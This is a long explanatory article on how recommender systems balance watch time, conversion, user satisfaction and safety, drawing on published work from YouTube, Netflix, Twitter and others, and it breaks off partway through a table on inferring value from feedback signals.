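# Conflicting objectives in recommender systems: watch time, conversion, satisfaction, safety and constrained ranking

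## How a recommender chooses what to show, and what it is told to maximise

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for each person from a stock too large for anyone to look through, and puts them in order. Recommenders fill YouTube's home page, the feeds of social networks, the "similar items" strip in an online shop and the list of hotels on a booking site. They use records of past behaviour to estimate what a person would do with each item, and rank the items with the best estimates first. Because an item that gets many clicks may get few purchases or poor feedback later, whoever builds a recommender has to decide what it should maximise.

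The earliest systems mostly avoided that decision by asking people directly. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, collected ratings that readers gave with a single keystroke, and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix also began by asking for ratings, in stars. But according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop of researchers, platform staff and journalists, most people would not rate every post or film, so designers turned to what people did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s Google News was using click histories to personalise its pages. Current systems combine clicks, comments, watch time and many other signals. The switch brought far more data, but people click on an item before they have read or seen it, so a click does not give their opinion of it as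 a rating does.

### One request, from billions of videos to a page

Suppose someone is watching a video on YouTube and the recommender has to list what to watch next. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which describes YouTube's ranking system, divides the work of a large video recommender into four stages.

The first stage is candidate generation. A detailed model cannot score billions of videos while a page loads, so faster methods first narrow them to a few hundred. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes several such methods running side by side at YouTube: one matches the topics of the current video, another fetches videos that people have often watched along with it, and a third uses the viewer's own history. By late 2025 a language model did part of this job. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) represents each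 video as a short string of codes and trains the model to generate the codes of videos the viewer is likely to click. A handcrafted reward determines which clicks are used for training, so candidate generation already depends on someone's judgement of what makes a good click. Later stages cannot recommend a video that this stage leaves out.

Some companies have tried to use a model of this kind for the whole recommendation process. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that such models still mostly supply candidates to a separate ranker. One example is OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, which generates 512 candidates per request. When Kuaishou showed viewers the model's own top picks, time spent in the app was only 0.01% higher than with the older multi-stage system. It rose by 0.54% when a second model chose among the 512 candidates.

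The system then predicts how likely the viewer is to click on each candidate or press "like", and how long they would watch. It does this with a multitask model, a single neural network with shared layers and a separate output for each behaviour. Zhao and colleagues published an early account of such a model, with outputs for engagement, such as clicks and watching time, and for satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Sharing one network can make predictions worse when the behaviours are only weakly related, so they divided part of it into small "expert" networks and let each output learn which experts to use. In a live test, the version with eight experts raised time spent watching recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with a smaller model without experts. An ordinary network that used the same amount of computation raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%. Both measures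 rose because the model predicted better, which can happen even when engagement and satisfaction conflict.

Position also biases the training data. People click on the top item in a list partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on those clicks without correction would learn to repeat the old order. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that models the effect of position during training and receives no position when the system is running. This raised their engagement metric by 0.24%.

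The list of predicted behaviours has grown since. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube models that predict saves, shares, downloads, subscriptions and dismissals as well as clicks and watch time. The models also predict pairs of actions, such as saving and sharing the same video. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026) describes a ranker that predicts brief and sustained viewing, along with chatting, following and spending over a 14-day window.

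The third stage, ranking, turns all these predictions into one number per video. In 2019 YouTube's engineers multiplied the predictions together with weights they had tuned by hand. Wu and colleagues replaced the hand-built formula that was in use by 2024 with a small learned function. It assumes that a viewer reads down the list and, at each video, clicks, moves on or leaves. The best order then comes from sorting the videos by

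score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

where the lift is the future satisfaction expected if the viewer clicks this video, minus the future satisfaction expected if they leave the list without clicking anything. The subtraction looks fussy, but people who leave this list may well return through the home page or the search box, and a click deserves credit only for what it adds to that. Wu and colleagues tested what happens without it, by setting the value of leaving to zero. The satisfaction credited to this page's recommendations went up by 0.2%, and the total for YouTube went down by 0.46%. The same data and much the same model made one page look better and the platform worse, because the engineers had changed what counted.

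The last step is re-ranking. The recommender scores each video separately, so the ten highest-scoring videos could easily all be about the same politician. Re-ranking rules adjust the list as a whole, for variety among other things.

### Two videos, two orders

Four objectives run through the rest of the subject:

- **Watch time** is the number of minutes people spend viewing.
- **Conversion** is an action with direct commercial value, such as a purchase, a booking or a paid sign-up.
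- **Satisfaction** is a person's considered judgement that what they were shown was worth their time, which platforms usually measure by survey.
- **Safety** means keeping harm low, for instance by limiting how often people come across material that they or trained reviewers judge harmful.

Two objectives can conflict, as in this example with invented numbers. A recommender has one slot left and two candidates for it, a compilation of road-rage clips and a guide to fixing a leaking tap.

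| | Road-rage clips | Tap repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 8% |
| Average minutes watched after a click | 8 | 5 |
| Share of those who click who would call it worth their time | 35% | 80% |
| Expected minutes per 100 showings | 80 | 40 |
| Expected satisfied viewers per 100 showings | 3.5 | 6.4 |

The clips rank first by minutes watched, by a wide margin, but the tap video ranks first by satisfied viewers. More data or a larger model would not resolve this conflict, because it could exist even if every prediction in the table were perfectly accurate. Somebody has to decide how many minutes one satisfied viewer is worth, or choose one quantity to maximise while keeping the other above a set minimum.

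### From a company's goal to a model's training target

In ordinary talk "what the algorithm optimises" can mean several different things, and arguments about recommenders often go wrong by mixing them up. Take a subscription video service. Its goal is to be worth paying for. The metric it reports is retention, the share of members who are still there some time later. The objective its ranking model is trained on may be something else again, say the minutes a member will watch. Those minutes are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one the company cannot observe directly, or cannot observe soon enough. (Retention is arguably a proxy as well, since some people go on paying for a service they have stopped enjoying.)

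Each step down this chain can lose part of the original goal. Partnership on AI gives the example of early news recommenders, which treated a click on a headline as evidence that the article was valuable to the reader. Clickbait gets the click without providing the value. Making a metric into a target also changes its meaning, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Why not train and test on the real thing? Mostly because it hardly moves. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, writes from Netflix, where "north star" is the term for a metric that directly measures business success, such as retention. The vast majority of changes to a digital product, recommendation algorithms included, have effects on retention so small that only very large experiments can detect them. Engagement responds much more readily. Unfortunately the readiest proxies tend to be the less faithful ones: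 *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports an inverse relation between how sensitive a proxy is in the short term and how well it picks up long-term movements in the north star. Chou's way round this is to judge each experiment on a blend,

*a* × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − *a*) × (effect on the north star)

where *a* lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when past experiments show the two effects moving closely together, and it shrinks towards zero as the experiment grows, because a large enough test can measure the north star by itself. This governs which changes a company launches. It does not alter what the ranking model learns from.

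### What an A/B test can show

Most of the evidence in this field comes from A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of its system and compares the groups' average results. Only chance separates the groups at the start, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the difference between versions.

*Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) reports an experiment at the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus. Three models ranked the "similar items" strip, one trained to predict clicks, one additions to the basket and one orders. They used the same features and three million examples each. A fourth group of shoppers saw a baseline ordering that used no ranking model. After twelve days, with about 1.8 million showings of the strip per group, the order-trained model had raised the value of goods sold more than five times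 as much as the click-trained model, but it had also lost a small, statistically significant share of clicks. The models differed only in their training target, so the choice of target affected sales. The factor of five may somewhat overstate the advantage of training on orders, because the baseline already captured click patterns well and the click-trained model did not raise clicks significantly. The experiment also covered only one retailer for less than two weeks.

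*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, puts the number of these tests at 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year for any platform with over ten million monthly users. They typically last three days to three months. At YouTube, each arm usually includes tens of millions of people, so even tiny effects can be detected. In one of the home-page tests that Zhang and colleagues report, a change to the multitask model raised "valued watch time" by 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%) and cut low-quality impressions by 0.24%.

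That precision applies to what the test measures, which is often narrower than what people care about. Companies track their business outcomes by the quarter or the year, but the workshop's participants agreed that it is infeasible to run ordinary experiments for that long, so they extrapolate from short ones.

Small tests can also be biased because the old system still serves most users. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes this problem at the gaming platform Roblox. Creators have no reason to adapt to a new version that reaches only a few users, and the training data still comes mostly from the old one. Roblox tested a new thumbnail format in two phases and found no significant effect in either, but its analyses after launch showed gains. The paper gives no figures, and its two examples do not separate adaptation from other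 things that may have changed after launch. The mechanism is still plausible, and it usually favours the existing system.

Creators also complicate A/B tests. If a platform splits only its viewers, both groups watch the same creators, so any effect the new version has on a creator's audience spills into both arms. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) avoids this by splitting creators as well as users, which makes it possible to count how many creators stay active under each version, a difference that an ordinary test would miss.

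### Who wants what

Creators are one of several parties with a stake in the order of a list. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022), a survey of the field, uses a hotel-booking site to show how their interests can conflict. The guest wants somewhere cheap and near the centre, which may already be conflicting goals. Each hotel owner wants as many suitable guests as possible to see the hotel. The site takes a commission, so it earns more by steering guests towards slightly more expensive rooms. But it also has to give every hotel a fair amount of exposure, or owners will stop listing with it.

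More groups have a stake in a video or social platform. Viewers want something worth their time, but what they want in the moment is not always what they would choose on reflection. Creators want an audience, and often an income from it. Sellers want buyers. Advertisers pay for the attention of likely customers and prefer not to appear beside material that embarrasses them. The platform wants revenue and returning users, which gives it a reason, up to a point, to look after the other groups. It can also affect people who may never open the app, such as the target of a false rumour or the citizens of a country whose politics take place partly in its feeds.

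The data covers these parties very unevenly. The platform records every tap a viewer makes, and sales and advertising revenue reach the company's accounts within days. A discouraged creator may make fewer videos, but the drop can take months to appear. People who do not use the platform produce no behaviour there to predict, so a ranking system takes account of them only if someone decides that it should and finds something to measure.

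## Watch time and other engagement signals

An engagement signal is a record of something a person did on a platform. Video recommenders learn from dozens of them, but most of the debate is about clicks, watch time, completion rate and reactions.

The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times items are shown. A click shows only that a title and thumbnail made someone curious. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks several promising thumbnails, but each video turns out to be a fan talking about the match in a bedroom. A system that counts clicks scores each of these videos as a success. On TikTok, YouTube Shorts and similar feeds, videos play automatically, so there may be no click to count. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*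 (2026) calls the click-through rate a misleading proxy for satisfaction on such feeds.

Companies average watch time per play, per showing (counting a showing that nobody clicked as zero) or per session. A two-hour film can rank first on minutes per play and last on minutes per showing, because hardly anyone starts it. Watch time also doesn't record why someone kept watching. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mend the Measurement Gap* that a long watch can mean enjoyment, passive consumption or inattention, and a short one can mean dislike or that the viewer quickly got what they came for.

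Completion rate is watch time divided by the length of the video, so a viewer who watches 45 seconds of a one-minute clip has completed 75% of it. Some companies use a yes-or-no version, such as whether the viewer got past the halfway point. Completion rate shows how well a video held viewers' attention relative to its length. It doesn't measure total watch time, and it penalises a repair guide that answers the viewer's question in the first minute.

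Reactions are deliberate responses such as likes, dislikes, shares, comments and subscriptions. They are better evidence of an opinion than watch time is, but most people rarely give them. *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms* (Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra) reports about 1,090 likes, 310 shares and 4 comments for every 10,000 plays that passed the app's threshold for success, based on a week of data from 41 million users of a large short-video app. People's habits and motives also differ. Someone may share a video to mock it, and YouTube notes that some people share nearly everything they watch, including videos they would rate one or two stars.

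### Why YouTube switched from clicks to minutes

In early 2011, the team behind YouTube's search and recommendations cared most about views. According to Business Insider, its engineers applied machine learning to the recommender to maximise clicks, and views surged. They then noticed that people were switching quickly from one video to the next without finishing any.

YouTube's blog post *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) announced that time watched would now be the main ranking signal, with clicks secondary. It compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had flicked past it while channel surfing. A second post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, added that YouTube wanted suggestions that increased viewing time over the whole session, including the next video and the ones after it.

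The switch immediately reduced YouTube's views by 20%, while total watch time rose. It seems to have been an improvement for viewers, since videos with misleading thumbnails get little watch time. It also suited YouTube, which noted in the second post that households watched several hours of television a day and that it therefore had "a lot of growing to do". YouTube also told creators there that more watching meant more revenue. Its argument about viewers was a single sentence saying that if people were watching more, they must be happier with what they had found.

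### Training a model to predict minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the system YouTube built around watch time. Its ranking model estimates expected watch time per showing, which combines the chance of a click with the minutes watched afterward. The model uses weighted logistic regression, a small change to a standard way of predicting clicks.

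Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicked showings divided by the number of unclicked ones. YouTube's engineers gave each clicked showing a weight equal to the time watched, and each unclicked showing a weight of 1. The model then learns

odds = total minutes watched / number of unclicked showings

Suppose that YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 50 people click and watch for five minutes each. The odds are 250 / 950 = 0.263, and the true average is 250 / 1,000 = 0.25 minutes per showing. The two are close because few showings lead to a click. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* works through the derivation. The odds equal expected watch time multiplied by 1 / (1 − click rate), so they overstate it by about 5% when one showing in twenty gets a click and by 100% when half of them do. The method therefore suits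 a page of thumbnails much better than a feed where every video plays. Later systems often predict minutes directly. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) replaced weighted logistic regression with Tweedie regression and reported more viewing time and revenue in a live test.

Ranking by predicted watch time can reduce total watch time if the model ignores how likely people are to click. *Combining Models for Better User Satisfaction in Video Recommendation* (Florian, Drdák and colleagues, 2020) describes a live test of such a model at the Czech web company Seznam. The model learned only from videos that people had played, and it chose videos four times as long as those chosen by a model that predicted clicks. Views fell by 69% and total watch time fell by 23%. Combining predicted clicks and predicted viewing in one formula raised total watch time by 26% to 28% and reduced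 views by about a fifth.

### Duration bias

Duration bias is the effect of a video's length on its engagement metrics. Long videos can accumulate more watch time, and short ones are easier to finish. For example, if people watch a 20-second clip for 10 seconds on average and a 400-second video for 100, the longer video has ten times the watch time but half the completion rate (25% against 50%). Neither metric shows which one people liked better, because length produces much of the difference.

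Yes-or-no labels have the same problem. Saket and colleagues compared two simple definitions of a successful view: watching more than 20 seconds and watching more than half the video. The 20-second threshold favours long videos, since a 15-second clip can never meet it in a single play, while the half-video threshold favours short ones. A recommender that learns from either label will show more videos of the favoured length, and creators notice this. As early as 2012, YouTube was criticising creators for shortening their videos to raise retention rates and for padding them to collect minutes.

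Most corrections compare each view with other views of similarly long videos. Saket and colleagues grouped videos by length in one-second intervals and gave each view a watch-time percentile within its group. Watching 10 seconds of a 20-second clip would score 60 if that was longer than 60% of views of 20-second clips, and watching 100 seconds of a 400-second video could get the same score. Labels based on these percentiles correlated better with people's return to the app than fixed thresholds did. The correlations were still weak, at about 0.09 for return after one day and 0.12 after seven, and they don't show that better labels cause people to return. Other methods account for the fact that a video's end cuts the measurement short. Someone who finishes a 15-second clip might happily have watched a minute of it, so these methods estimate how long the person would have kept watching.

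Chang and colleagues added a more elaborate correction to YouTube Shorts. One part of their model predicts as much of the viewer's behaviour as it can from only the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the circumstances of the session. A second part uses all the available information to predict what the first part could not, and the ranking score comes from this second part. In a 14-day A/B test, the correction raised the platform's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% without worsening its guardrails, the other metrics that a launch must not harm. The paper does not define the enjoyment measure, so it is hard to know how much this gain matters to viewers.

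All these methods can overcorrect. If people really get more from documentaries than from clips, comparing videos only with others of similar length removes that difference along with the bias. Adjusting for length also cannot distinguish ten minutes that someone enjoyed from ten they regret.

### Does more use mean more value?

YouTube's one-sentence argument rests on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that we learn what people want from what they choose.

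1. People are free to choose what they watch and when they stop.
2. They choose what they value most, so their choices reveal value.
3. Therefore a feed that people use more gives them more value.

Ranking by watch time is appealing partly because it leaves the judgement to viewers. A company that ranks by anything else has to decide what is good for other people, and they have obvious reasons to distrust a company with that decision.

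People open an app voluntarily, but when the next video starts by itself, they keep watching unless they choose to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest may eat nearly all of them while hoping that the host will move the bowl, but a host who takes the empty bowl as a request for more will refill it. The paper also cites two experiments in which researchers induced people to stop using social media. The participants did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. If every hour on those platforms had been worth more than the alternative, stopping should have made them less happy. The experiments concern whole platforms, so we cannot tell from them which posts or minutes people were better off without.

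As for the second premise, a choice reveals at most what someone expected at the time, from the options on the screen. The Wimbledon fan's clicks show what the fan hoped to find. Continued watching is better evidence, because by then the viewer knows what the video is like, but people can regret that too. In YouTube's own account, someone who spent more than a decade building the recommender concedes that "not all watchtime is equal" and admits to having stayed up late watching random videos. Researchers who audited Twitter's feed found a similar gap, at least for political posts, between what the engagement-based ranking selected and what people said they wanted.

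The conclusion can fail even if both premises hold. Suppose a learner can take a short course of two videos worth 4 each or a long one of ten videos worth 1.5 each, and the best alternative use of the time is worth 1 per video. The learner gains 2 × 3 = 6 from the short course and 10 × 0.5 = 5 from the long one. If a platform offers only the long course, the learner will freely and sensibly take it, and watch time will be five times as high as with the short course.

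Ranking by watch time can favor the worse feed when viewers fail to stop. Suppose a viewer watches 13 videos of equal length on feed A. Measured against the viewer's best alternative, three are worth +2 each and ten are worth −1 each, for a total of −4. On feed B, the same viewer watches five videos worth +1 each, for a total of +5. A platform that ranks feeds by watch time will pick A. Feed A does contain the best videos, and if the viewer could stop after those three, it would be worth +6 and would beat B.

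In this example, the platform chose between A and B by showing each feed to a different group and comparing the minutes watched. Revealed preference infers what people prefer from their choices among available options, but each viewer in an A/B test sees only one version. Viewers in group A therefore can't show that they would have picked B, except by leaving.

### A model of a viewer in two minds

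Kleinberg and colleagues model this worry mathematically. They assume that the platform wants only to make users better off, so any harm in the model comes from misreading people rather than from greed. Each user has an impulsive self that reacts to the item on the screen and a second self that thinks ahead. In the model, the user's real preferences are those of the second self.

- Each item is worth *v* on average to the thoughtful self, as long as that self still wants more. The time it takes could have earned *W* elsewhere.
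- After each item the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability *q*. Otherwise it is done, and further items are worth nothing to it.
- Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, which the paper calls the content's moreishness. When that happens the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Only when it does not happen can the thoughtful self end the session.
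- The thoughtful self knows all this about itself, and opens the app only if it expects a visit to be worth it.

The user wants 1 / (1 − *q*) items on average, and then watches another *p* / (1 − *p*) because the impulsive self keeps going. For anyone who opens the app, therefore,

expected length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

expected value = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

Both formulas contain the same two parts, but unwanted items add to length and subtract from value. Suppose that *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so the user wants five items and gains 2 from each, and that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

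| Moreishness (*p*) | Items watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises to 14 items while the value to the user falls. In the last row, the user expects to lose more than they gain from a visit, so they stay away. The platform's dashboards show a long run of successful launches, then the sudden loss of one of its heaviest users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user gets no net value from the visit.

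Platforms should not necessarily minimise moreishness, because people often like the content that grips them. If *v* rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* goes from 0 towards 1, for example, engagement and value to the user grow together until *p* = 0.55. Value then falls, and is back to zero at *p* = 0.94, where engagement peaks and sessions are about three times as long. Longer sessions also mean happier users when the platform raises the quality of its content without making it more moreish. Session length alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

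The most engaging content can differ from the most valuable in just two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may keep people wanting more for longer while giving them less per item, as the long course did. Ruling out both makes engagement a fairly safe target. If *p* never exceeds a small number *a*, and the value of all available content lies within *b* of some level *v*₀, then the user loses at most 2*b* × (length of the ideal session) + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*) / (1 − *a*) in value when the platform maximises engagement. With *a* = *b* = 0.1, *v*₀ = 3 and an ideal session of five items, this bound is about 1.3.

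The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured *p* for a real feed. It assumes that items are drawn independently from an unchanging pool and that users accurately predict their own lapses in self-control, which many people do not. Someone who repeatedly expects to watch five videos but watches fourteen would keep opening the app long after visits had stopped being worthwhile, so the sudden departure might never happen. The most disputable assumption is that the self who plans ranks above the self who watches. A person who plans to watch lectures but spends an hour laughing at sketches has not obviously made a mistake, and a platform that always favored the plan would be tiresome. Still, the main result requires only that some of the watching is unwanted by the viewer's own standards.

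### What happens when a system pushes harder on a proxy

A recommender that optimises only weakly for watch time may serve people quite well. As it gets better at maximising watch time, its results tend to move further from what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes precisely when this happens. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, a shared limit prevents all of them from rising at once, and a machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of them.

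In one model, a recommender's designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People's attention is limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four quantities add up to no more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality because they are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so the total is 16 and the proxy is 2. The system shifts attention towards revenue and quality, the two attributes it measures. When all four attributes stand at 5, the proxy has risen to 10 and the total to 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can still go up. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The proxy and the total are then both 14.1, which leaves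 the total lower than at the start. An engineer who checked early on would have seen the proxy and the real goal rising together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, it leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. Their stronger result, that the loss can grow without limit, requires two further conditions. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must either be impossible or make things worse, as happens, for instance, when each attribute brings less and less benefit relative to its cost. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. In the example it could not fall below zero, so the damage stopped at 14.1.

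Limited attention makes the shared limit plausible for recommenders, but other parts of the model fit them less well. It assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system optimises it fully, whereas companies revise their objectives and stop well before that point. A system that has not yet reached the limit can also improve several outcomes at once through better predictions, as YouTube's multitask model did. The theorem is therefore a reason to revise a proxy regularly, but it does not predict how any given feed will turn out. It also points to two remedies: hold the omitted attributes steady while the system maximises the rest, or keep updating the proxy to cover whatever people currently care about most. YouTube's move from clicks to minutes is an example of the second.

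A small error in a proxy can be enough to steer a system away from its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy's only error is to reward an intermediate step, at a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. After reaching the goal, the system must wait a long time before it can earn more, so it scores highest by staying on the intermediate step forever. Watch time is a similar step, because people have to spend time on a video to get something out of it. A system rewarded for that time has an incentive to prolong it.

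### Why platforms keep using engagement anyway

Defenders of engagement signals argue that there is no practical alternative. Watch time is recorded for every play and is available as soon as the play ends. A recommender has to estimate how much a particular video will appeal to a particular person, even if the video was uploaded an hour ago, and Kleinberg and colleagues put the volume of survey answers orders of magnitude below that of behavioural data. Removing the profit motive would not solve this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser plug-in that reorders a person's feed purely for that person's benefit. Without another source of information, the plug-in would also have to rank first whatever the person engaged with most.

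This argument supports collecting engagement data and learning from them much more strongly than it supports making them the target. There are too few survey answers to rank billions of videos, but they can show whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, and so whether a platform is in the safe or dangerous case of the two-selves model. The Shorts model from Chang and colleagues goes further in using behaviour as evidence. It infers from each view how much the person consumed, how strongly they responded, and whether the response was positive or negative. The ranking score excludes the strength of response, because a tendency to react does not indicate liking. The model learned to distinguish good reactions from bad ones using likes, dislikes and survey answers, which are the scarcest data the platform has, and could not have done so from watch time alone.

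## User satisfaction, and how far it departs from engagement

Satisfaction is the considered judgement that something was worth one's time, and it differs from both enjoyment and engagement. Someone might find a six-minute report on a famine upsetting but be glad to have seen it. That viewer is satisfied without having enjoyed the report, and the platform records only six unremarkable minutes of watch time. Another viewer might laugh through hours of a dating show, until two in the morning, and decide the next day that it wasn't worth staying up for.

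Viewers may judge a binge differently depending on when they are asked. A viewer might give each episode four stars as it ends and still regret the evening spent watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, distinguishes item-level surveys, which ask about one post or video, from user-level surveys, which ask about a session, a day or the platform as a whole. Some platforms ask people at the start of a visit how the last one went. The answers could reveal regret about a binge, but the models that predict survey answers for ranking mostly use item-level surveys, so a feed can score well on every video even when the viewer regrets the session.

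Wellbeing is broader still, since it depends on health, work, family and other things that a feed barely affects. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about recent ranking changes and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had received the changes and a holdout group that had gone six months without them. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Platforms may still affect wellbeing in ways that these experiments miss, such as by changing what creators make for everyone. But wellbeing provides almost no signal for training a ranking model. Even satisfaction with the platform as a whole hardly changes, so companies mostly use people's judgements of single items.

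### Valued watch time

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube's current help page lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the system's two goals. The company's main published measure of satisfaction is valued watch time. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their viewing time as valued only if they give it four or five.

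In the invented example of the road-rage clips and the tap repair guide, valued watch time reverses the order. The clips earn 80 minutes per 100 showings and the guide earns 40. If viewers value 35% of the minutes they spend on the clips and 80% of those they spend on the guide, the clips have 28 valued minutes and the guide has 32. The margin is narrow because the measure still counts minutes, so an hour-long documentary rated four stars counts twenty times as much as a three-minute explanation rated five. The cut-off also treats a three-star video the same as a one-star video.

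YouTube sends out millions of surveys a month, according to Social Media Today. That is few compared with the more than 80 billion signals its system learns from daily, and almost all views go unrated. YouTube therefore trained a model on the answers it gets and uses it to predict how everyone else would have answered. To check the predictions, it compares them with real answers kept out of the training data.

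Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used item-level surveys in this way. Their models predict answers from features of the item, the user and the user's engagement, so behaviour still serves as evidence of satisfaction. The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for only 4% of the variation. Such predictions are still useful across many recommendations. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, showing people the better-scoring half of the candidates raises average satisfaction by about 0.16 standard deviations, and a platform gets that gain over billions of showings. For a single viewer and a single video, though, the prediction is not much better than a guess. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some kinds of content than for others (cats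 and politics, for example).

Surveys are one of several inputs. In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said that the weight of each signal varies with the person and the device. Time spent may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where the button is easier to press. YouTube published no data with the interview. In June, it had replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, giving up one of its few explicit negative signals.

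### Who answers, and what they are willing to say

Surveys have a big advantage over likes and comments because the platform can choose at random which users to ask and which items to ask about, whereas a small minority of users produce most of the engagement.

A platform can't choose who answers its satisfaction surveys, so the results can be biased. As a made-up example, suppose YouTube surveys 10,000 viewers, half of them satisfied, and 4% of the satisfied viewers reply but only 2% of the dissatisfied. It receives 200 happy answers and 100 unhappy ones, and concludes that two thirds of its viewers are satisfied. A model trained on these answers will reproduce the error. Testing it on held-out answers won't reveal the problem, because those also come from people who answer surveys. Weighting the answers by age or hours of use helps only as far as those factors explain who replies. There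 seems to be little public evidence on how large the bias is for any real feed.

Those who do reply tend to give high ratings. Workshop participants said it is hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". People may also give answers that make them look good, such as claiming to want more science and less gossip than they would choose on reflection. Survey designers sometimes get round this by asking indirectly. Several participants had found significant differences between asking whether a post makes *you* angry and asking whether it would make *people* angry.

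Sensitivity to wording gives the company a lot of freedom. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but the company's choice of question then partly determined what users were taken to want.

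Platforms also learn from controls such as "not interested", "see less like this" and "block". On most platforms, only a few percent of users ever use controls other than the follow button, but low use is weak evidence that people don't care. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. People also use controls tactically, for instance to report an opponent's posts, so some platforms limit the weight of any one person's clicks.

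Negative feedback is rare but still very useful. At Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. In 2022, Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the small cross in the corner of a post, and added the model's predictions to its ranking. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

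### Inferring value from one trusted signal

A platform has dozens of behaviours to interpret, and an engineer who weights each one by hand is guessing how strongly a reply or a retweet indicates that the user valued the item. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposes estimating this from data. It treats whether the user valued the item as a hidden yes-or-no variable. The designer picks one behaviour, the anchor, whose relation to value seems clear, and the method uses it to estimate how strongly each of the others indicates value.

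They tried this on Twitter's recommended notifications, using three days of data from millions of users. They chose the "See less often" button as their anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They rejected the like button because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

The simplest version of the method takes one line of arithmetic. If only people who did not value a notification press the button, then

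P(valued, given a behaviour) = 1 − (press rate after that behaviour) / (press rate among unvalued notifications)

Suppose people press the button on 1% of all notifications and half of all notifications are unvalued. The press rate among unvalued notifications is then 2%. If people press the button on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, the probability that they valued one of these notifications is 1 − 0.2/2 = 90%.

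Now suppose that people press the button on 1.5% of the notifications they click. By the same formula, a clicked notification has only a 25% chance of being valued, below the 50% for notifications in general. Milli and colleagues got results like this from an early version of their model. They found that people often click on a notification to see what it is before deciding they want fewer of them. Clicking therefore makes pressing the button more likely whether or not the notification was any good, so the model needs a separate press rate for unvalued notifications that people clicked. If that rate is 4%, the chance of value after a click becomes 1 − 1.5/4 = 62.5%.

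The actual estimates changed in the same way when the model allowed for this:

| Behaviour | Estimated chance of value, ignoring the effect of clicking | Allowing for it |
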